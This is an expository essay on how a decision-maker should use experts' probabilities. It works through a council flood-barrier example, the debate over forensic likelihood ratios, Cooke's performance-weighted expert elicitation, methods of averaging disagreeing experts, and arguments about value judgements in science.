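Floods come in 18 of the 900 winters, which matches the councillor's own probability of 2%. The hydrologist says "10%" before 10 of those 18 floods (55.6%) and in 90 of the 882 winters without a flood (10.2%). The ratio of these two rates is about 5.4, so Bayes' rule raises the councillor's probability from 2% to 10%. If the hydrologist says "1%" instead, the same calculation lowers it to 1%.

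These expectations satisfy Reflection, and for anyone who has them, adopting the expert's number is a quick way of updating on it. Lindley called such an expert "probability calibrated", which Valsecchi explains as the decider adopting the expert's opinion as her own. Unlike ordinary calibration, which depends only on the expert's record, probability calibration also depends on the decider. A hydrologist whose forecasts have matched the frequency of floods across the country will not be probability calibrated for a councillor who knows about the tree.

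### Whether a layperson can supply the likelihoods

The councillor consulted a hydrologist because she knows little about rivers. To use the method, she must judge how probable a forecast of exactly 10% would be before a flood and how probable it would be otherwise, which seems harder than the question she started with. If she makes up these two probabilities, 60% and 10%, the resulting 10.9% is no more reliable than they are. French warns that without calibration data, decision-makers cannot assess the quality of experts' judgements, and that an expert's confidence is no substitute for the data.

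One answer is that she seldom needs exact figures. She should vote for the barriers if the report is more than about 2.6 times as likely before a flood as otherwise. If she is unsure whether it is 4 or 10 times as likely, her credence in a flood might be anywhere from 7.5% to 17%, but she should vote for the barriers either way.

Another is that she can update without a full set of likelihoods. Christian Genest and Mark Schervish (1985) studied a decider who is willing to specify only a few features of how forecasts and events go together. Her new credence then takes the form:

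new credence = old credence + *λ* × (forecast − forecast she expected)

The factor *λ* measures how strongly the councillor responds to a surprise. If she expected the hydrologist to say 3% on average and sets *λ* at 0.5, her new credence is 2% + 0.5 × 7%, or 5.5%, just enough to favour the barriers. With *λ* at 0.3, she reaches 4.1% and waits. If *λ* is 1 and she expected a forecast equal to her own credence, her new credence equals the hydrologist's number, so adopting the forecast is again a special case.

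The most practical answer is to look at records. Suppose the hydrologist gave forecasts this high before 12 of the last 20 floods in the region, and in a tenth of the winters without one. The councillor can get her ratio of 6 from these figures without understanding hydrology. But she has to check that the hydrologist made those forecasts the same way as the current one. French argues that when an analyst has broken a problem into parts for an expert, one should test the two together, perhaps along with the model. By that standard, a record that the hydrologist built up with an old flood model is weaker evidence about her forecasts with a new one.

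None of this helps a councillor with no records and only a vague sense that hydrologists know their business. If that vague sense leads her to a ratio of 2, she will reach 3.9% and wait, even if the hydrologist is excellent. Defenders of adoption can fairly say that she would do better to take the hydrologist's number. But only her trust in the hydrologist could justify that, and if she has that trust, she already believes the hydrologist would speak quite differently before a flood than in a safe winter, so her ratio of 2 understates her own view.

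### Whose likelihood ratio a juror should use

Forensic scientists have argued over the same question since 2017, because many of them report likelihood ratios to courts. A scientist who finds that a bloodstain matches a defendant's DNA may say that the match is 1,000 times more probable if the defendant left the stain than if someone else did. This approach is attractive because it lets the scientist evaluate the stain while the court judges from the other evidence how likely the defendant is to be guilty.

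Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, deny that Bayesian decision theory supports this arrangement. Both are statisticians at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government laboratory. They restated the argument in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) with three equations. Bayes' rule for the decision-maker (DM), here a juror, is:

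posterior odds (DM) = likelihood ratio (DM) × prior odds (DM)

For the expert it is:

posterior odds (expert) = likelihood ratio (expert) × prior odds (expert)

A juror who takes over the expert's ratio uses a hybrid of the two:

posterior odds (DM) = likelihood ratio (expert) × prior odds (DM)

Bayes' rule requires only that one person's probabilities be consistent with each other. A juror can therefore depart from the hybrid equation, which combines the juror's odds with an expert's likelihood ratio, without being inconsistent.

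The two ratios can differ even when the expert and juror have the same data. Lund and Iyer imagine a machine that tosses a coin eight times and gets five heads followed by three tails. Someone who is sure the machine is fair gives the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads. Someone who doesn't know the machine's bias but assumes it is constant says 0.6. A third person, who suspects that each toss tends to resemble the one before, says roughly 0.3. All three have followed Bayes' rule. A forensic expert's ratio also depends on such assumptions, and a juror who just multiplies by it treats them as facts.

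The expert's task is also harder to separate from the juror's than it looks. As Lund and Iyer point out, a likelihood ratio generally depends on prior probabilities for particular scenarios, which the expert cannot know. For example, the probability of a match if the defendant did not leave the stain depends on who else might have left it. In an invented case, about one person in 1,000 has the DNA profile, which gives the expert's ratio of 1,000. A juror thinks that if the defendant is innocent, there is a 5% chance that his brother left the stain, and that a brother would share the profile with probability 10%. For this juror, the probability of a match if the defendant is innocent is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.006, and the ratio is about 168.

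### A reported match with a ratio of 1,000

Suppose the juror forgets about the brother. On the other evidence, the odds that the defendant left the stain are 1 to 100. If the juror multiplies them by the expert's likelihood ratio of 1,000, the posterior odds are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

A second juror starts from the same odds but thinks that when two samples come from different people, the laboratory wrongly reports a match 1% of the time. She assumes that the laboratory would certainly report a match if the defendant left the stain. If he did not, it could report one because of a coincidence, with probability 0.1%, or a mistake, with probability about 1%. The total is about 1.1%, so her likelihood ratio is 1/0.011, or about 91. Her posterior odds are 0.91 to 1, which gives a probability of about 48% that the defendant left the stain, whereas the first juror is fairly confident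 that he did.

A more discriminating DNA test would barely help the second juror. If only one person in a million had the profile, the hybrid equation would give odds of 10,000 to 1. Her own ratio would rise only to about 100, because nearly all her doubt is about mistakes, so her probability would be 50%.

If she thought the laboratory's false-match rate was one in 10,000 instead, her ratio would be about 909 and her probability about 90%, close to the first juror's. In their 2017 paper, Lund and Iyer accept that a juror may use the expert's ratio when it is near enough to her own. She also has to find out whether the expert's ratio of 1,000 already allows for mistakes, or she might count them twice.

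### The published replies

In *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) call Lund and Iyer's criticism a straw man because nobody defends the hybrid equation. They agree that the equation is indefensible and that jurors must form their own ratios. In their account, the scientist explains her ratio and the methods and data behind it, and then faces cross-examination. The jurors then accept, reject or modify her ratio, though probably without thinking in terms of odds. They may defer to someone who knows more, but they don't have to.

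Lund and Iyer answered the charge of attacking a straw man with quotations. In 1992 Bernard Robertson, who later co-signed the 2018 reply, and Tony Vignaux advised experts in paternity cases to tell the court, in effect, "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". In 2018 Alex Biedermann, Silvia Bozza and Franco Taroni suggested that a scientist might tell readers that her findings multiply whatever odds they hold by 1,000. Such a statement is true only for someone who has already adopted the scientist's ratio, so the charge seems unfair. But Lund and Iyer concede that they know of nobody who explicitly tells jurors not to use their own ratios. The two sides agree on the mathematics and disagree mostly about what a juror will understand when an expert says "1,000".

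Colin Aitken and Anders Nordgaard defended the hybrid equation in a 2018 letter that Lund and Iyer quote at length. They considered what someone would conclude if they knew everything the juror knows and everything the expert knows. Under certain independence assumptions, they argued, that person's posterior odds would equal the expert's ratio, based on what the expert knows, times the juror's prior odds, based on what the juror knows. The juror could then benefit from the combined information by multiplying the two.

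Lund and Iyer found a gap in the derivation, which assumes that two independent events remain independent once a third fact is known. This is not always true. If you toss a fair coin twice, the first result doesn't help you predict the second unless you also know that both tosses landed the same way up. The derivation needs the stronger condition that what only the juror knows makes no difference to how probable the expert's findings are, both if the defendant left the stain and if he did not. An alibi usually meets this condition, because it has no bearing on how common a DNA profile is, but the juror's knowledge that the defendant has a brother does not.

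Lund and Iyer say that assuming the stronger condition amounts to assuming the conclusion. This seems too harsh, since a court could check in each case whether the condition is plausible. Their stronger objection to the letter is that an expert's ratio reflects modelling choices as well as information. Two people can share everything they know and still disagree about whether a machine drifts.

Aitken and Nordgaard also wrote a commentary with Taroni and Biedermann that relies on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose the value of a piece of evidence depends only on its probability if the defendant is guilty, say 0.8, and its probability if he is innocent, say 0.2. Adding the irrelevant fact that a coin landed heads halves both probabilities, to 0.4 and 0.1, but should not change the value of the evidence. The difference between the probabilities falls from 0.6 to 0.3, while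 their ratio stays at 4. Good proved that only the ratio, or something calculated from it, passes this test in general.

This is a strong argument for measuring evidence by likelihood ratios, and Lund and Iyer accept it. But Good was describing a single judge who weighs evidence for himself, a case he said he chose to avoid the complication of several people's probabilities. His proof shows what kind of number a juror should form, but not that an expert should supply it.

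### Reporting performance instead of a ratio

Lund and Iyer want experts to tell the court how their method has performed in cases where the truth was known. They illustrate this with an expert who compares fragments of glass and says only "identified". A juror who knows nothing about such experts assumes only that they say "identified" more often when the fragments come from the same source. If she spreads her credence evenly over all the pairs of rates that fit this assumption, the rates average 2/3 for fragments from the same source and 1/3 for others, so her likelihood ratio is only 2.

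Suppose the expert reports tests in which she said "identified" for 95% of the pairs from the same source and 5% of the pairs from different sources. With the same method, the juror's ratio is about 10 after 20 tests of each kind and about 16 after 100 of each kind, and it approaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, as the number of tests grows. A juror whose prior odds were 1 to 100 would move from a probability of about 2% with no tests to 16% with very many.

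A juror does not need to understand chemistry to treat an expert's answer as evidence. Most people could not follow how a laboratory analyses glass with a laser and a mass spectrometer, but Lund and Iyer think they could easily understand that experts using the technique had made no false matches in 100 blind tests. The form of the expert's answer also matters much less than usual, because a juror who knows how often an answer comes up in each kind of case can interpret it whether it is a number, a phrase or a score on an arbitrary scale. Lund and Iyer therefore advise experts to use whichever form has performed best.

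They also say that a statistician who has narrowed the possible models to those that fit the data has no special expertise in choosing among them. They think she should report the range of results from the plausible models, because a single figure could lead jurors to think that any reasonable person would get much the same answer. Gittelson and colleagues regard all this as normal practice already. They add that differences between models fitted to the same data often account for only a small part of what could change the likelihood ratio, and that every probability, even that of a die roll, rests on judgements. They mainly fear that if courts require ample data before allowing likelihood ratios, experts without such data will go back to flatly asserting a match.

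In *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024), Lund and Iyer applied Morris's method directly to forensic opinions and renamed the hybrid equation "Deferential Bayes". They criticise treating validation as a yes-or-no question. A juror told only that a method "has been validated" does not learn how many tests there were, how hard they were, or what the experts said in them.

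One of their examples shows how an expert's words can carry a weight that the expert did not intend. A firearms examiner compares a cartridge case from a crime scene with cases fired from a suspect's gun and reports "inconclusive". Suppose that in tests the examiner said "inconclusive" for 40% of the pairs from different guns but only 10% of the pairs from the same gun. The report would then be four times as likely if the suspect's gun had not fired the cartridge, so it would count in his favour.

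Lund and Iyer admit that choosing a distribution to represent one's initial uncertainty is hard and can seem arbitrary even in simple cases, and suggest that this may be why so few forensic writers recommend the method. They also admit that under Bayes' rule alone, an expert's accent or clothes could sway a juror. They therefore add a requirement from science, not probability theory, that jurors start out sceptical and trust the expert only as far as test results support. Someone must still judge whether the tests resemble the case, since a smudged fingerprint from a door handle may be much harder to compare than the prints in a validation study.

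### Reliance as a decision

A juror who has reached 48% still has to decide whether to rely on the expert's report. *Decisionalizing the problem of reliance on expert and machine evidence* (2024) treats this as a separate decision. One can model it with two losses, one from relying on a report that is wrong and the other from disregarding a report that is right. Relying has the lower expected loss if the posterior odds that the report is right exceed the first loss divided by the second.

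The table gives the highest ratio of losses at which a juror should rely on the reported match, for different prior odds:

| Prior odds that the defendant left the stain | Using the expert's ratio of 1,000 | Using the second juror's ratio of 91 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 1 to 10 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 1 to 1 | 1,000 | 91 |

Suppose a juror thinks it 20 times as bad to rely on a false match as to disregard a true one. If the prior odds of a match are even, she should rely on the report whichever ratio she uses. If they are 1 to 10, she should rely on it if she adopts the expert's ratio but not if she uses 91. If they are 1 to 100, she should not rely on it with either ratio. The council's threshold comes from the same kind of comparison. Needless barriers would waste £1m and waiting before a flood would lose an extra £19m, so the threshold is odds of 1 to 19, or 5%.

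This approach shows that no likelihood ratio is high enough to rely on in every case. It suits a final choice, such as whether to build, better than it suits a single piece of evidence in a trial. A juror who decides early to treat the match as certain, or to ignore it, loses information. She could instead keep her 48% and combine it with the next witness's testimony.

A related mistake is to treat a method's general reliability as the chance that a particular report is right. Biedermann separates the two in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*. The second juror thinks the laboratory reports a false match for only 1% of samples from different people, but she gives this match a 52% chance of being false because the other evidence made it very unlikely that the defendant left the stain.

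Software now produces many of the ratios that courts hear. *Scientific imperialism* (Biedermann and Kotsoglou, 2025) classes the output of programs that interpret DNA profiles as machine-generated evidence. In principle, a juror who updates in Morris's way treats a program's number the same as a person's. She asks how often that number would come up if the defendant had left the DNA and how often if he had not.

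An international standard, ISO 21043-4:2025, now permits the flat assertions that Gittelson and colleagues feared. A forensic practitioner may state a categorical conclusion if she judges that the observation would be impossible under any alternative explanation. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) object that this appeal to impossibility raises a profound theoretical problem that lawyers and scientists have rarely examined. The expert assigns the evidence a probability of zero if the defendant is not the source, which makes her likelihood ratio infinite. A juror who adopted that ratio would become certain that the defendant left the trace, however strong his alibi, unless she had already ruled him out completely. The second juror, who still allows for a 1% rate of false matches, would use a ratio of 100 and reach a probability of only 50%.

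## Experts who disagree and experts with different values

The council's hydrologist puts the probability of a flood at 10%. Suppose the councillor also consults a hydrologist from a nearby university, who says 2%. The £1m barriers are worth building at 10% but not at 2%. The councillor cannot adopt both numbers, and she does not know enough hydrology to tell who has reasoned better.

### Choosing between experts without being one

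Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. He assumes that she has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to test the experts against. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use instead:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
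- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

The councillor can seldom judge the technical premises of an argument about rivers. But if the two hydrologists debate in front of her, she may notice that one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as an indirect sign of expertise, though he warns that coaching can make witnesses look better informed than they are.

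Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the papers funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Counting the experts who agree can mislead, because an extra opinion is evidence only if the expert had some chance of noticing a colleague's mistake. Suppose the councillor puts the probability of a flood at 2%, then hears a hydrologist's warning that she considers six times as likely before a flood as otherwise. Her probability rises to 10.9%. If a second, equally reliable hydrologist independently reaches the same conclusion, she should multiply her odds by six again, which raises her probability to about 42%. If he repeats whatever the first hydrologist says, he would have repeated the warning whether or not a flood was coming, so the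 councillor should stay at 10.9%. Goldman shows that the same is true if he repeats the first hydrologist only 80% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to do so when the first is wrong. A small group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a large group that follows one leader.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can provide evidence if they chose their leader for her skill. A hydrologist whom forty engineers have decided to copy is probably better than one whom nobody copies. But this case seems to satisfy Goldman's own test, because the engineers are more likely to copy the hydrologist when she is right.

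Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can sometimes check them without being an expert, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. The council, however, must decide about its barriers long before anyone can check the experts' claims against what the river does.

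### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives experts a track record in an afternoon. Before the experts answer the real questions, they answer test questions from their field to which the analyst already knows the answers but they don't. In an American study of food poisoning, for example, researchers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016.

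For each question, an expert names three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. If she is calibrated, then over 20 questions about one answer should fall below her lowest value, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above her highest. Her calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. Two invented experts show how sharply the score falls:

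| | Below lowest value | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above highest value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect pattern | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly overconfident | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Very overconfident | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's answers are, which is higher when her intervals are narrower. The product is her weight, unless her calibration score falls below a cut-off, in which case her weight is zero. Informativeness rarely makes up for poor calibration. To earn the same weight as the slightly overconfident expert, the very overconfident one would have to be about 4,500 times as informative.

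The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The analyst scores it on the test questions as though it were another expert's, and chooses the cut-off that gives it the highest score. To use the method, the council could ask the hydrologists how high the river will rise and read the probability of a flood from their combined answer.

Averaging experts' probabilities is different from averaging the values they name. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe two experts whose 90% intervals run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. In the food-poisoning study, 200 samples tested positive. The average of the experts' middle values was 533, but the middle values of the combined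 distributions were close to 200.

### What the validation studies found

The test questions show that many experts judge their own uncertainty poorly. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. In a later set of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores low enough for a standard statistical test to reject them at the 5% level.

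To test whether the weights help, Cooke and colleagues calculated them from 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the combined forecast on the rest, repeating this for every such split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that one-sided would occur about twice in ten million times. The typical score with performance weights was 1.63 times as high as with equal weights. The performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated on the new questions, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54, but they scored higher overall because they were more informative.

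The differences between experts' scores might be due to chance. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each invented expert received answers from many real ones. If the differences were only chance, the real panel's average calibration score would be in the top 5% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. Some people are evidently better than others at this task, at least across one set of questions.

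The method assumes that experts who do better on the test questions will also do better on the questions that matter. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a survey of how clinical trials use expert opinion, notes that performance on the two kinds of question has to be highly correlated. A hydrologist who knows last winter's river levels well might still predict the next fifty years poorly. The validation studies cannot rule out this possibility, because they check the weights only against more test questions.

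The score also treats the test questions as independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, cites a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. If attacks rose unexpectedly around the world that year, a perfectly calibrated expert would miss many of these answers for the same reason. In Calleo's simulations, dependence between questions caused up to 68% of calibrated experts to fail a test that only 5% should fail. He estimates that in three published studies, 18 to 21 questions provided as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates depend on how he models the dependence.

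Correcting for this did not improve the forecasts in his simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected score is too harsh on every expert, but it still tends to rank the better ones higher. The original weights may therefore be good enough for a council that only wants a good forecast, but not for one that wants to know whether an expert is calibrated.

A poor expert can also receive a large weight. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts whom Calleo analysed had calibration scores below 0.001, but the method gave one of them 98.2% of the weight.

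Other ways of combining experts' judgments may do as well as Cooke's. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) compares a Bayesian method with Cooke's and with equal weights on 45 studies. It finds a 99.9% probability that the Bayesian method scores better on average than equal weights, but only a 66% probability that it scores better than Cooke's. The case against weighting all experts equally is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular alternative.

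The same pattern appears when the "experts" are language models. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's idea, with a different scoring formula, to models that gave probabilities for the answers to exam questions. On a hard set of questions, weighting three strong models instead of averaging them equally raised their combined accuracy from 86.0% to 88.0%. With seven models of mixed quality, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.8%, but the best model alone reached 88.0%, so weighting mainly kept the weak models from lowering the panel's accuracy.

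### Averaging 2% and 10%

If the councillor has no reason to prefer either hydrologist, she can give them equal weight and use 6%, though neither believes it. Any average that gives the council's hydrologist more than 37.5% of the weight favours the barriers.

Suppose everyone then learns that the ground upstream is saturated, and both hydrologists consider this six times as likely if a flood is coming as if it is not. The councillor can update the average, or she can ask the hydrologists to update and average their new numbers:

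| | University hydrologist | Council's hydrologist | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first, then update | 2% | 10% | 6%, which becomes 27.7% |
| Update first, then average | 10.9% | 40% | 25.5% |

The two orders give different answers because the new evidence also affects how much to trust each hydrologist. The one who thought a flood more likely was less surprised by the saturated ground, so she now deserves a little more trust. Updating the 6% accounts for this automatically, but averaging the new numbers with equal weights does not. If saturated ground has a probability of 60% before a flood and 10% otherwise, the council's hydrologist gave it a probability of 15% and her colleague 11%. Weighting their new numbers in that proportion, about 58 to 42, raises the second answer to 27.7%.

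The councillor could avoid the problem by taking the geometric mean of the hydrologists' odds, which is the square root of their product. Their odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 49, so the geometric mean is 1 to 21, a probability of about 4.5%. Evidence that is six times as likely before a flood as otherwise turns this into odds of 6 to 21, or 22.2%, whether the councillor averages or updates first. But 4.5% is below the council's 5% threshold. Before the news about the ground, the councillor would therefore choose the barriers using the ordinary average and wait using the geometric mean, from the same two forecasts.

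Roussos cautiously recommends the ordinary average, but argues that many of the theoretical reasons for preferring one formula are irrelevant to real policymaking. He also argues that choosing the weights involves value judgements, because someone has to decide which scoring rule will measure the experts' performance. Cooke's weights, for example, give up a little calibration for narrower intervals. A council that fears false security more than a vague answer might not want that trade.

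### Whether anyone owns the average

The 6% is the councillor's own probability if she thinks each hydrologist is equally likely to have assessed the evidence correctly and would adopt the number of whichever one has. The weights then reflect how much she trusts each of them, and she can defend them as she would defend trusting a single expert.

If the councillor averages the hydrologists' probabilities only because it seems fair, she may not want to accept everything that follows from the average. Suppose both hydrologists think that floods have nothing to do with interest rates. The council's hydrologist gives a rise in rates a probability of 60%, and her colleague gives it 20%. The average probability of a rise is 40%, and the average probability of both a rise and a flood is 3.2%. Under the averaged probabilities, learning that rates have risen therefore increases the probability of a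 flood from 6% to 8%. Both hydrologists would reject this. The councillor could accept it only if she thought that a hydrologist who was right about interest rates was more likely to be right about floods.

The experts might instead talk until they agree. Roussos describes the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Those whose answers fall outside the middle half of the range have to give their reasons. If the experts all came to believe the same number, it would be a probability that several people hold. But Roussos cites the volcanologist Willy Aspinall's criticism that when participants know each other's identities, they often move towards the view of the person thought to be the leading expert, however strong or weak the arguments are.

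Cooke's method instead produces an optimised combination of the experts' judgments. Research Outreach's *Structured expert judgment using the Classical Method* (2021) describes this combination as a "virtual expert" whose probabilities the real decision-maker can adopt. Its calibration is scored on the same test questions as the human experts'. If the councillor trusts a hydrologist because of the hydrologist's record, she seems to have as much reason to trust a combination with a better record, even though nobody held its probabilities before she adopted them.

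That is a good reason to adopt the number, but unlike a hydrologist, a virtual expert can't explain why a flood is likely or work out what difference the tree under the bridge makes. Its weights can also depend heavily on which test questions are used. In a study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights after leaving out three of the 16 test questions at a time. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one calculation, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests validate the method of weighting, not any particular combination. The councillor who adopts the number would therefore have to defend the method, the test questions and their relevance to her river.

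### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

Since probabilities are hard to combine, a decision-maker might instead ask what each person recommends and act when they agree. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed the danger of this in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), where two gentlemen both want to fight a duel because each is confident that he will win.

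Suppose winning is worth 1 to each man, losing −5 and not fighting 0. Each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, so he expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.4, and prefers to fight. But if they fight, one will win and the other will lose, so their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. No single probability of the first man winning would make both want the duel, because he needs it to be above 5/6 and his opponent needs it to be below 1/6.

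A council could easily face a similar case. Residents on both banks of a river might support a relief channel because each side is sure it would send floodwater to the other. Their unanimous vote would be a poor reason to dig the channel.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler conclude that society need not follow a unanimous preference that depends on contradictory beliefs. They require society to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Given their other assumptions, society's utilities must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted average of theirs. This is an argument for the ordinary average, though it concerns citizens with a stake in the outcome more than advisers without one.

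The duel depends on the men having different utilities as well as different beliefs. If two hydrologists use the council's figures for costs and losses, and both find that the barriers have the higher expected utility, then so will anyone who uses a weighted average of their probabilities. The councillor can rely on such an agreement, but not if the hydrologists have brought in their own views about what a flood would cost, so she needs to know the probabilities behind their advice.

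### Using more probabilities when more is at stake

If the councillor cannot accept 6%, or any other single number, as her own probability, she can still use a set of probabilities and compare options by the lowest expected utility each has under any probability in the set. This rule doesn't specify how large the set should be. A wide set makes the rule very cautious, while a narrow one may exclude the correct probability.

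The decision theorist Brian Hill proposed that a person should use a larger set of probabilities when more is at stake. In his account, she has several sets, each contained in the next, and she is more confident that the larger ones are wide enough. She may use a small set for a minor decision, but an important one requires a set in which she has more confidence.

For example, the councillor might use 6% alone for minor decisions, the range from 2% to 10% for more important ones, and a range from 1% to 20%, which allows for both hydrologists being wrong, for the most important of all. She now faces two choices:

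| | Cost of protection | Loss in a flood | Probabilities used | Highest expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boathouse | £2,000 | £20,000 | 6% | £1,200 | Leave it |
| Town, if barriers cost £2m | £2m | £20m | 1% to 20% | £4m | Raise the barriers |

The cost of protection and the loss in a flood are both 1,000 times as large for the town as for the boathouse. Anyone who maximised expected utility with a single probability, and valued money in proportion to its amount, would have to make the same decision in both cases. The confidence approach allows the councillor to act on her best guess for the boathouse and refuse to do so for the town.

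Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill applied the approach to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors often state how likely a finding is and how confident they are in that judgement. A policymaker with little at stake could use a precise finding that the authors hold with medium confidence, while one with much at stake would look for a vaguer finding that they hold with high confidence. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg extended the approach to insurers who have many hurricane models, building the sets from the models' results. Roussos presents this as a way to avoid the problems of averaging.

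One difficulty is that the stakes depend on how the decider groups her choices. If the council owned 1,000 boathouses and considered them one at a time, it would protect none. If it considered them all at once, it would be deciding about £20m and would protect every one. A defender can say that the council should consider them together because one flood would destroy them all. That seems right, but somebody then has to judge which decisions belong together.

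Under this approach, the decider no longer has to believe that a flood has a probability of exactly 6%, but she has to endorse the ranges and a policy on how much confidence each kind of decision requires. Experts can help with the ranges, but the council has to decide how cautious to be with the town's money.

### Whether scientists can leave the values to others

That division of labour assumes that experts can provide probabilities without making value judgements. Richard Rudner denied this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Parker's example, people would demand stronger evidence that a medical procedure for children is safe than that a batch of shampoo bottles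 meets its specifications.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Suppose the hydrologist puts the chance of a flood at 10% but has to declare whether the river will stay low. Someone who could move a £2,000 shed for £800 can reasonably assume the river will stay low, but the council cannot. No single declaration suits them both, though both can use the 10% figure.

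Defenders of Rudner answer that the probability is uncertain too. A hydrologist who reports a probability of 10% has judged the figure accurate enough to report, and that judgment again depends on how much harm an error would do. Parker observes that replacing the exact figure with a range does not answer the argument, because someone must judge the range good enough. But she also asks whether a scientist who has done her best to represent all her uncertainty has any further duty to consider the consequences of being wrong.

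The philosopher Eric Winsberg objects to Jeffrey on different grounds, starting with how scientists build climate models. Many methods calculate the probability of a change in climate from the spread of results across models. Those results depend on past choices, such as which process to add next and how to represent it. Often no scientific reason settles such a choice, and Winsberg thinks social values then do. Modellers put more work into predicting surface temperature than into predicting the height of a pressure level in the upper air because people care more about temperature. They may also prefer a formula that tends to err in the less harmful direction.

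In principle, a scientist could correct for all this when she forms her own credence. Winsberg argues that no scientist can do so in practice, because she would have to know how each of countless choices, many made long ago by other people, should affect her belief.

Jeffrey's defenders can admit that values influence which subjects scientists study. They deny only that values should affect the probability a scientist assigns once the evidence has been gathered. Winsberg's argument challenges this narrower claim, because it implies that two groups with the same knowledge of the climate but different priorities could build different models and report different probabilities.

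Parker replies that Winsberg exaggerates the influence of values. When science does not settle which process to add to a model, practical considerations often do. The modellers may already have code for one process, know more about it, or find it easier to fit into the model. They may also concentrate on clouds and rainfall because errors there would spoil predictions of almost everything else. That is a scientific reason, even if it does not single out one choice.

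Parker also argues that values have less effect on coarse estimates, because these are more robust than exact ones. A scientist might be able to say that warming is unlikely to fall more than 2°C outside the models' range, without knowing how the results would have differed if her predecessors had made other choices. Parker acknowledges that neither objection completely defeats Winsberg's conclusion.

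### Adopting a number that reflects someone else's priorities

Parker's point about practical considerations is only partly reassuring to a decision-maker. Suppose the engineers who built the flood model spent most of their time on summer droughts and represented melting snow with a crude formula. The model puts the probability of a flood at 8%, but with a better formula it would have been 12%. If the potential loss were £10m, the threshold for raising the barriers would be 10%, and the council would leave them down because of the crude formula. The error would be the same whether the engineers neglected snow because farmers were paying them or because they already had the code for droughts.

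The reason does matter when the councillor has to defend the decision. Townspeople can reasonably object if a number she presented as a neutral forecast reflects another group's priorities. She can't remove every such influence, but she can ask what the engineers built the model to predict and how much its results change when they replace the formulas that matter most for floods. If the results range from 8% to 12%, she can use that range.

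The decision-maker should also ask whether the experts have adjusted their numbers to be safe. Suppose the council's hydrologist believes the probability of a flood is 4%, but reports 10% because she thinks missing a flood is much worse than giving a false alarm. The council's calculation already includes the £20m that a flood would cost. By using 10%, it counts the harm twice and spends £1m to avoid an expected loss of £0.8m by the hydrologist's own estimate. If she worries about the consequences of a mistake, she can take longer to check her work or report a wider range. Given her actual estimate, the council may still decide to be more cautious than its expected losses require, but its members will know they have made that choice and can explain it to the town.

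## Whether a statistical or AI system can be the trusted expert

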